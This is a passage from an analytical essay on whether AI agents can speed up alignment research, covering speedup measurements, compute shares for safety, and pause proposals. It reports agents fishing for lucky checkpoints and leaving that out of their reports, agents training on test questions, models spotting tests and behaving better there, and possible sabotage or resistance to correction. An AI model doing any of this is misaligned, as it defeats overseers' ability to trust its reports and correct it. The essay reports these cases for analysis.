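They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, a theory that treats an AI system's behaviour as that of a character its training has selected. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong. Papers can also share a method, or reviewers with the same biases. Agents copied from one model tend to share its blind spots. Repeating an experiment many times, as Leike suggests, protects against chance errors but not against a false assumption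 that every repetition shares.

This problem also arises outside AI. Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, have proposed drawing networks to show which pieces of evidence depend on each other, but these networks can include only the connections someone has thought of.

### Two possible remedies

People can't train agents to make these judgements well just by rewarding work that looks right to them. One alternative is to train agents on a related task that people can check, and rely on the skill carrying over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests are bad at measuring honesty, the agent learns how models behave in bad tests. And people can't confirm that the skill has carried over without judging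 the new designs, which is the task they found difficult.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI models' skill at writing doesn't show that ability spreads to fuzzy tasks without special effort, because people can reliably judge writing and developers could therefore train for it directly. Reliable predictions about harder tasks would need either a much better theory of how training carries over or a way to check at least some of the results. In his 2022 post, Leike warned that developers who rely mainly on untested generalisation are "flying blind", because they can't tell when it stops working.

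Leike prefers scalable oversight, which Bowkis and colleagues also consider. To assess whether an agent is safe, people might ask separate questions about each experiment and combine the answers. This helps if each question is easier than the original, but some will still need difficult judgements. For instance, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a far more capable agent. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each question correctly.

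They also assume that the answers are easy to combine. In a debate between two AI systems, the argument can work like a proof, where the conclusion follows if every step is right. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities. As the three tests show, people can get each probability right and still get the combined probability wrong by a factor of a hundred. Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that handles this satisfactorily.

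Reviewers could reduce the problem by relying on a few important studies, but if an agent picks the studies, reviewers have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents carry out a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. People could examine these new studies carefully. A separate agent would then try to predict the older research's conclusions from the new studies alone, to test how well they represent it. However, new studies that accurately summarized mistaken research would also do well on this test.

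Much of the research that Bowkis and colleagues recommend resembles Carlsmith's plan. They would test oversight methods on questions that are easy for specialists but hard for everyone else, and on finished research projects that a model has not seen. Carlsmith expects automated researchers to make rapid progress on such experiments. Bowkis and colleagues would also test whether agents can forecast sets of related events, which would directly measure how well the agents combine correlated evidence.

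### From one generation to the next

People have to decide whether the first automated researcher is safe to use without help from an earlier agent. After that, the plan is to bootstrap, with each agent providing evidence about the next, up to superintelligence. Supporters hope to keep each step small enough for the current agent and its human colleagues to manage. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* thinks today's models are a good place to start, because they are already "pretty smart and very aligned" and can monitor the next generation.

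Smaller steps make each assessment easier but require more assessments. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that ten are all correct is about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is about 90 per cent. A later generation might find and correct an earlier mistake, but this is less likely if it inherited the same blind spot. Meanwhile, the agent that was wrongly judged safe would be helping to assess its successor.

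Leike wrote in 2022 that the most urgent job for an automated alignment researcher would be to make its successor more aligned than itself. After ten generations, a flaw that shrinks by 10 per cent each generation is about a third of its original size, while one that grows by 10 per cent is 2.6 times as large. To know whether flaws are shrinking or growing, people need a measurement that stays accurate as the automated researchers become more capable.

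All of this assumes that no agent is deliberately working against its developers. A misaligned research agent could sabotage its work or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks developers who expect to depend on such an agent should first look for a different plan.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that if Agent *N* + 1 will do alignment research, people must assess its motives and also estimate whether they will be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent *N* + 2. An honest agent could still fail this second requirement if its work is too difficult for anyone to check.

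Under Leike's plan, people only have to align a human-level researcher, which then does the remaining alignment research. Carlsmith adds that people need not give up all oversight at that point. They could let the research continue without prior approval, review it as it appears and step in if they find a problem. This remains useful only while they can still recognise problems.

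## How much has AI sped up research so far?

The plan to hand alignment research to AI systems assumes that they will get results sooner than people would. AI companies publish many figures on how AI has changed their research, but most of these measure something else. It helps to separate three measures:

- Output per person is how much work one researcher gets done in a day.
- AI's share of the work is the fraction of the code, experiments or decisions that AI systems handle.
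- Time to a finished result is how long a project takes from start to end.

Suppose a researcher's projects each take ten weeks, and AI agents let her run four of them at once. Her output has quadrupled, and the agents may do 90 per cent of the work, but each project still takes ten weeks. If alignment research consists of long chains of steps, as Soares thinks, the time to a finished result matters most. Amdahl's law implies that if some steps stay slow, this time will improve much less than output or the share of work done by AI.

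### How fast does one AI agent work?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the ones before it. At 75 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a commercial model, it writes about 3,400 words a minute, more than twenty times as fast as people speak (about 150 words a minute). But it may need far more words than a person to reach the same conclusion, and it has to wait for its programs and experiments to finish.

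Anthropic's August experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour allows a rough estimate of the speedup that includes some of these delays. Each agent usually took 65 to 96 minutes per attempt, including about 30 minutes of training, which left at most 35 to 66 minutes to choose a method, describe it and write the code. If the human researchers used all eight of their hours to develop an idea, the agents worked roughly seven to fourteen times as fast. This somewhat overstates the agents' speed, because many of their attempts were small changes to earlier ones.

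METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, collected 5,305 records of its technical staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from January 2026 (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. For the seven people in the study, the estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the time they spent. These figures measure people's time, not the agents' speed. They also overstate the gain because people ask agents for code they would never have written by hand, a problem Epoch AI notes in a similar estimate of its own.

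It therefore seems fair to guess that agents work ten times as fast as a person on tasks they can do without help, which is twice the speed djbinder expects of early emulations. Agents can also work all 168 hours of the week, while people normally work about 40, so even an agent no faster than a person could finish in about a quarter of the calendar time if it never had to wait for anyone.

### Trials with software developers

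METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to test whether AI tools save time in practice. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in established software projects, on which they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

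Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to make them faster. The trial is good evidence against relying on people's impressions of their own speed, but it tested models that are now far out of date.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, AI reduced completion time by 18 per cent for the original developers and 4 per cent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the developers who benefited most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with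 AI and twenty without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

Time was also hard to measure in the trial. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each task. If an agent takes three hours on a task but needs only twenty minutes of its user's time, the user gets much more done per hour of work, but the result arrives only a little sooner, if at all.

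A newer design avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving it to everyone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This speedup is relative to Opus 4.6, so it leaves out whatever Opus 4.6 already added. It also counts only the hours people actively worked, so it measures output per person.

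Survey estimates are larger. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how much the developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's help.

### From 45 times the code to twice the progress

Anthropic has published figures on output per person and on Claude's share of the work, and METR has estimated how much faster the company's models are improving.

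| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that Claude wrote | over 80%, then over 90% | May and September 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude led | under 1%, then 26% | February and August 2026 |
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 or earlier | 8 times, then over 45 times | Second and third quarters of 2026 |
| Output per person, by the staff's own estimate | about 4 times | March 2026 |
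| Rate at which models improve, by METR's estimate | 1.9 times | Since October 2025 |

The earlier code figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. The output estimate is the median answer in an internal poll of 130 staff, according to the blog VibeCodeHQ. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes the later code figures from a securities filing. Anthropic estimated the 26 per cent in September, relying on ratings by its own models. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

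Code per engineer rose more than fivefold between the two quarters. Research is unlikely to have become five times as productive in the same few months, so the number of lines has probably become a poor measure of how much useful work people do.

In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold increase implied. One of the models treats research output as

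*Y* = *C*<sup>β</sup>*N*<sup>1−β</sup>,

where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was half, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8. All the models Kwa considered gave more than two. They assume that each line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. One commenter thought engineers might now be testing more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

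METR later measured the result more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main calculation. METR used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

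Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's main estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up depends heavily on the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of it, which would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate. AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, on which progress is easiest to score.

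Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic admitted in the private version of the same document that the factor might plausibly exceed two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

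Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

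In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International presented the interview as an explanation for faster Gemini releases. His statement may be compatible with the October report, because a company can release models more often without improving them any faster from year to year. If the two conflict, the October report deserves more weight because it relied on a measured trend, though AI's contribution could also have grown since then.

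DeepMind's October report also helps show that AI's share of the work is a poor guide to how soon results will arrive. AI wrote most of the code at both companies, but only one of them found that its models were improving much faster.

### Can agents do the research themselves?

Company-wide figures reflect the work of thousands of employees as well as AI. Several tests in 2026 instead gave AI systems a research problem and compared their work with that of human experts.

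*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which were trained too early to have seen that method. It gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

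Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain by a generous measure. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet it mentioned the repeats only briefly in its final report, and Sol omitted them from its report. Somebody would therefore have to check every result, which would use up part of the time saved.

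Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better, but still did not match it. This suggests that the agents had trouble both coming up with the idea and carrying it out. But the test used only one human method, and another might have been easier to find.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less structured task. In their "shadow evaluations", agents work on a question that human researchers have studied but not yet published on, and those researchers grade the agents' paper. The agents did all the engineering on two such questions, but the researchers rejected both papers. A second model with different software failed in the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the team, part of a Princeton project called CRUX, recorded its predictions before the runs. Two papers are a very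 small sample, and the graders had already settled on their own answers. But the graders knew the questions well and judged each paper as a whole, which no automatic score can do.

Agents do much better when somebody else has set the problem and there is a score to improve. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. In each of eight new research tasks, the model decided what to try and a separate coding agent carried it out, until the model had used 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours had passed. The study recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt at each task as the baseline.

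Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less sequential computation (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the models' final scores have risen no faster than before.

The result matters for serial research time because better choices reduce the number of experiments that must be run one after another. In the invented ten-year project, which included three years of experiments, researchers who thought five times as fast finished in 5.2 years. If they also needed 2.3 times less experimentation, the three years would shrink to 1.3 and the total to 3.5. That saves more time than speeding up their thinking from five to a hundred times normal. But TasteVal's tasks run on one chip for less than two days, and nobody knows whether the advantage would hold in experiments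 that last months.

Anthropic has tested a similar skill in real work by comparing the next step its researchers took at difficult points in their sessions with the one Claude would have taken. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researchers' judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Picking a good next step within a project is a narrower skill than deciding which project to start.

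### Old conjectures, proved in days

AI has achieved much more in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In autumn 2026, it proved or refuted a series of conjectures that experts had studied for many years.

One of them, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November, using a research system that runs an unreleased Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

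On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and is about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published both on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

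The proofs show that years of work without a solution are a poor guide to how much serial thought a problem still needs. Few people work on any one conjecture, most of them have other duties, and the missing tool may belong to a field they don't know. In 2025, local smoothing was still unsettled after 34 years of work, so a mathematician could easily have taken it for one of Soares's 25-year pieces, which no number of extra people can shorten.

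If the model worked at ten times a person's pace, its three-day run amounted to roughly 720 hours of human work, or 18 weeks at 40 hours a week. It may have followed many lines of thought at once, but no single line could have been longer than that. So either the remaining chain of reasoning would have taken a person only a few months, or the model could take steps that people had not managed in years.

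Two things limit how far these results generalise to other problems. The models started with concepts that people had spent decades developing, so they may have shortened only the last part of a long chain. The famous successes were also selected from many attempts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them. That is impressive, but of the remaining 90 per cent or more, some may need long chains of new ideas, while others may only need another attempt.

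A defender of Soares can correctly reply that all these problems were stated precisely before any AI system worked on them and have answers a computer can check, while alignment has neither advantage. But the proofs narrow this defense, because Soares's worry was about finding new concepts, and AI has now done some of that. OpenAI's models also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

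Solving problems and rebuilding a subject also overlap in human mathematics. Grothendieck, one of Soares's examples of a person who withdrew and rebuilt a field, was partly trying to prove the Weil conjectures, which were already precise. A well-posed problem can therefore require new concepts, and it provides a way to test whether they work. AI has not yet shown that it can develop new concepts where nobody knows what to prove, as when Einstein was looking for a theory of gravity. People would first have to turn more of alignment into precise problems, which could itself take a long chain of thought.

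In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the race to solve famous problems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026) accepts that AI can solve major problems, but argues that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Understanding has sometimes followed quickly. For example, experts had understood the Aaronson–Ambainis proof by the end of November. But OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on one day in October, and an expert who spent two weeks on each would need about 28 years to read them all. Many experts could share the work, but then none of them would understand the whole.

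A Lean proof may be enough for a mathematician who only wants to use a theorem. But Lean can't be used to check that a superintelligence has the right aims, because nobody knows how to state that as a theorem. Developers would have to understand why a proposed solution should work before they relied on it, so alignment research has to include the work of understanding, which is the slow part for mathematicians.

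### Which steps are shorter now?

AI has most clearly sped up coding, though the size of the gain is uncertain. Researchers also wait less for one another. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were posting fewer questions to an internal support channel, and that one team had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. For well-posed mathematical problems, finding a proof and checking it can now each take only days. Agents may also need fewer sequential experiments when someone has already defined the problem and how to score solutions.

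A training run takes just as long when an agent starts it. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any earlier month on record, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. It expects computing power to limit research more as other bottlenecks disappear.

People's attention is the other limit. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for about 25 hours in total for every eight-hour day of human work. Yet people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports newer OpenAI figures, in which agents completed 35 per cent of tasks of this length without help in October, up from 13 per cent in March. They managed 79 per cent when monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent when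 writing the software that runs finished models.

Suppose a project consists of five such tasks in a row, and an agent has a 35 per cent chance of completing each without help. If the chances are independent, it will complete all five alone in about one of every 190 projects. In the rest, somebody has to notice the problem and step in. If an agent does a day's work in 48 minutes but then waits until the next morning for a person to review it, that step takes no less calendar time.

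AI can even make reviewing slower. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made people more productive at coding, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, the gap came from code review, which took longer, drew more comments and sent more changes back for revision. Better agents would need less correction, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none of six leading models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

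There is little evidence yet that AI has helped researchers choose what to study any faster. At OpenAI, very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Agents may be able to do more of this work than researchers ask of them, but the two rejected papers suggest that people have good reason to keep doing it themselves when the questions are open-ended.

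## Would safety research gain more than capabilities research?

AI agents that speed up alignment research also speed up capabilities research, which brings the deadline closer. Suppose *T* calendar years would remain without them. If safety research runs *a* times as fast and dangerous AI arrives *c* times sooner, safety researchers can do

*aT*/*c*

years' worth of research before the deadline, measured at their original speed.

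Suppose the deadline is five years away, and the agents make safety research twice as fast (*a* = 2) and capabilities research three times as fast (*c* = 3). The deadline then arrives after 20 months, and safety researchers do 3.3 years' worth of work by then, compared with five years' worth without the agents. They gain only if *a* is larger than *c*.

The loss is greater if researchers have to repeat some safety work for every new model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they say people have to revise the benchmarks as models improve. If six generations of models come before the deadline and each needs half a research-year of testing and repair, that work takes three research-years. This leaves two years for new ideas out of the five available without the agents, and four months out of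 the 3.3 years available with them.

The best available estimate of *c* comes from METR. Its main figure is that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for *a*. If *c* is 1.9, alignment projects would have to finish almost twice as fast to keep pace with capabilities research.

### Why capabilities research may speed up more

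Capabilities research has clearer measures of success than safety research. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best models' scores rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to over 85 per cent by early 2026. His claim that a model cannot fake high performance is too strong, since some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on the test questions, but users soon notice if a model with a high score can't write working programs.

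A good score on a safety test can mislead for longer, because a model may recognise the test and behave well only during it. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1 per cent of transcripts, but researchers who probed its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29 per cent. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, the model behaved somewhat worse. An agent trying to raise a safety score could therefore succeed by making models better at spotting tests.

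Alignment researchers also have to decide what it means for a system to be aligned and what it should do when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions. Capabilities researchers can mostly leave these questions open.

Capabilities researchers also need to understand less of what their agents produce. By Lermen's estimate, 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. A capabilities team can ignore nearly all of it and keep whatever raises the score. If a safety team has to know why a method works, its agents may spend much of their time waiting for people to read their work. Capabilities research also has more funding, and most of its failed attempts do little harm.

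### Why safety research may keep up

As Leike pointed out, safety and capabilities research share much of their daily work, so an agent that writes training code or finds bugs helps both.

Faster research also speeds up only part of capabilities progress, because some of it comes from having more chips. Lermen cites estimates that the computing power of AI companies doubles every seven months and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance every eight. Taken together, effective computing power doubles every

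1 / (1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 3.7 months.

If AI made research on algorithms three times as fast but did not affect the supply of chips, the doubling time would fall to 1 / (1/7 + 3/8) ≈ 1.9 months, and capabilities would progress only 1.9 times as fast. The true speedup may be closer to three, since Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power in recent years.

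Capabilities experiments may also run short of chips sooner than safety experiments do. Readers of the forum post *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* suggested that safety research could therefore gain more from a sudden abundance of AI labour. The opposing view in the discussion relies on Anthropic's claim that it has to build frontier systems to do safety research on them. If that is right, alignment experiments will also need more and more computing power.

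Companies also have a commercial reason to solve some alignment problems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that unsafe or uncontrollable systems are of little use for automated research or as products, so alignment difficulties might hold back capabilities. Carlsmith expects the problem of evaluating AI research to slow the automation of other fields too, which gives companies a strong incentive to solve it. He warns that the solution may come too late in an intelligence explosion to help with alignment. Mistakes may also matter less in those other fields, so a method good enough for them might not be good enough for alignment.

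Commercial pressure works best on failures that customers notice, such as a coding agent lying about finishing its work, because those failures reduce sales. It would do less to prevent a model from behaving well only until it is capable enough to resist correction, since the model would sell well until then.

### How much computing power goes to safety?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* breaks down how the company used its computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research took about 12 per cent. The two figures may overlap, and they don't show how much of the AI-driven research was about safety.

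Six per cent is a small share compared with what people have asked for or promised. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which never received it. But 6 per cent of Anthropic's research spending is still a lot of money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research, safety's share was about $300 million, enough to repeat the $18,000 weak-to-strong experiment more than 16,000 times.

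Raising the share to 30 per cent would give safety research five times as much computing power. With the λ of 3/4 from the "stepping on toes" model, progress would be about 3.3 times as fast. The extra computing power would help a lot if the work divides up well, but it would do little for a chain of steps that each depend on the last.

The source of the extra computing power also matters. Taking it from customers raises *a* and leaves *c* the same, while taking it from capabilities research raises *a* and lowers *c*. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a company that starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capabilities research, 5 per cent in safety and 45 per cent serving customers. In the model, the company takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating coding to building AI that surpasses the top human experts.

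Gan assumes that the speed of research grows with the square root of its computing power. Moving half of the computing power used for capabilities research to safety would therefore slow capabilities research by about 30 per cent at any given moment, while giving safety research six times as much computing power as before. In this model, the company's total computing power doubles every six months, which makes up for much of the cut, so the company would finish in about 22 months, only four months later than before.

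Gan's model favours taking computing power from customers if the chips used for capabilities research can start serving customers as soon as that research is finished, because delaying the research would then hurt customers a lot. But Gan also cites one company's accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With a research share that large, the model favours taking computing power from capabilities research instead.

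Gan estimates that extra safety work, paid for by customers and done mostly early, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The estimate depends on assumed levels of risk and on how much safety research reduces them, which nobody knows. The argument for starting early is more robust, because anything researchers learn early protects people for longer.

### Would companies switch at the critical moment?

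The plan to automate alignment research assumes that companies will use their agents for it. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* gives reasons to doubt this. AI companies already employ many human researchers, and most of them work on capabilities. According to the post, companies will probably use human-level AI systems the same way. Some companies say they have to advance capabilities now to stay competitive. But the first company to build human-level AI will probably have a rival only a few months behind, so it could keep giving the same excuse until its systems are dangerous.

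The companies might reply that today's systems are far from dangerous, and that they will change priorities when the risk is closer. The post's author would find this more convincing if the companies were already being careful. A commenter objects instead that companies may not need to change priorities. If they always spend 5 per cent of their resources on alignment, that 5 per cent will produce far more work once AI does it, just as the problem is becoming harder and more urgent. In effect, the commenter is claiming that *a* will keep up with *c*. A constant share doesn't guarantee this, for the reasons Lermen gives, though a larger share would improve the odds.

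Since September 2026, leaders of two AI companies have proposed a form of switching. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mostly because AI is helping to build its successors. He wants companies to slow down and use the time for alignment. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. With *a* = 2, that extra time would add two to four research-years to the 3.3 in the example.

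His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes promises easier to check but doesn't slow anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits on their models' capabilities and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. According to Kaplan, the limits would rely partly on a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the proposal but warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.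 A company could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think the race may be incompatible with safety. Neither shows that the companies are insincere, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. This is why the proposals depend on outsiders being able to check what each company does.

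As a check, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every use of their chips, sort the uses into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing power and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. Under Gan's square-root assumption, capabilities research would then run at about 55 per cent of its former speed, since √(20/66) ≈ 0.55. A *c* of 3 would fall to about 1.65, and the five-year example would yield six research-years instead of 3.3, even if safety research received none of the freed chips.

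Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder for companies to relabel capabilities work as safety work, but it could also restrict useful alignment research. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing power, an auditor could easily detect a cut in capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent, but not whether a company had doubled its safety research from 4 to 8 per cent.

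### Are institutions the bottleneck?

Some forecasters expect most alignment research to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months, when AI systems are capable enough to do it and the danger is close. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, traces this expectation to the assumption that alignment research is limited by how capable AI systems are, so its productivity will rise along with the risks. The paper argues that this assumption is wrong because structural barriers hold automated alignment research back more than a lack of intelligence does, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity.

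Suppose a company needs 18 months to design trustworthy tests, train reviewers and decide who can stop a release. If the critical period lasts nine months and the company starts when it begins, the company will be ready nine months too late, and smarter agents will produce more research than anyone can evaluate. In the formula, *a* stays close to one while *c* rises, so with *c* at 3, five years would shrink to about 1.7 research-years.

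The fate of OpenAI's Superalignment team fits this argument. Anthropic's two experiments fit it less well, because small teams got useful results on scored tasks within days, without a new institution. The paper's claim therefore seems strongest for fuzzy tasks, where someone has to judge the work and act on that judgement.

In a note from March 2026, the researcher David Demitri Africa says the bottleneck is formalising problems and judging which ones matter. More capable AI systems might eventually help with both. They could also help build institutions by drafting tests or training reviewers, but a company would still have to give someone the authority to delay a profitable product, which it could do today.

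### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

If a pause holds back capabilities research while safety research continues, each year of it adds *a* research-years. To get back to the five research-years available without any speed-up, the example needs a pause of

5/2 − 5/3 ≈ 0.83 years,

or ten months.

OpenAI has paused twice, for much shorter periods. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pauses gave OpenAI time to respond to particular problems, and they show that a leading company can stop training when it wants to. But they can't have added much research time, because OpenAI's rivals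 kept working.

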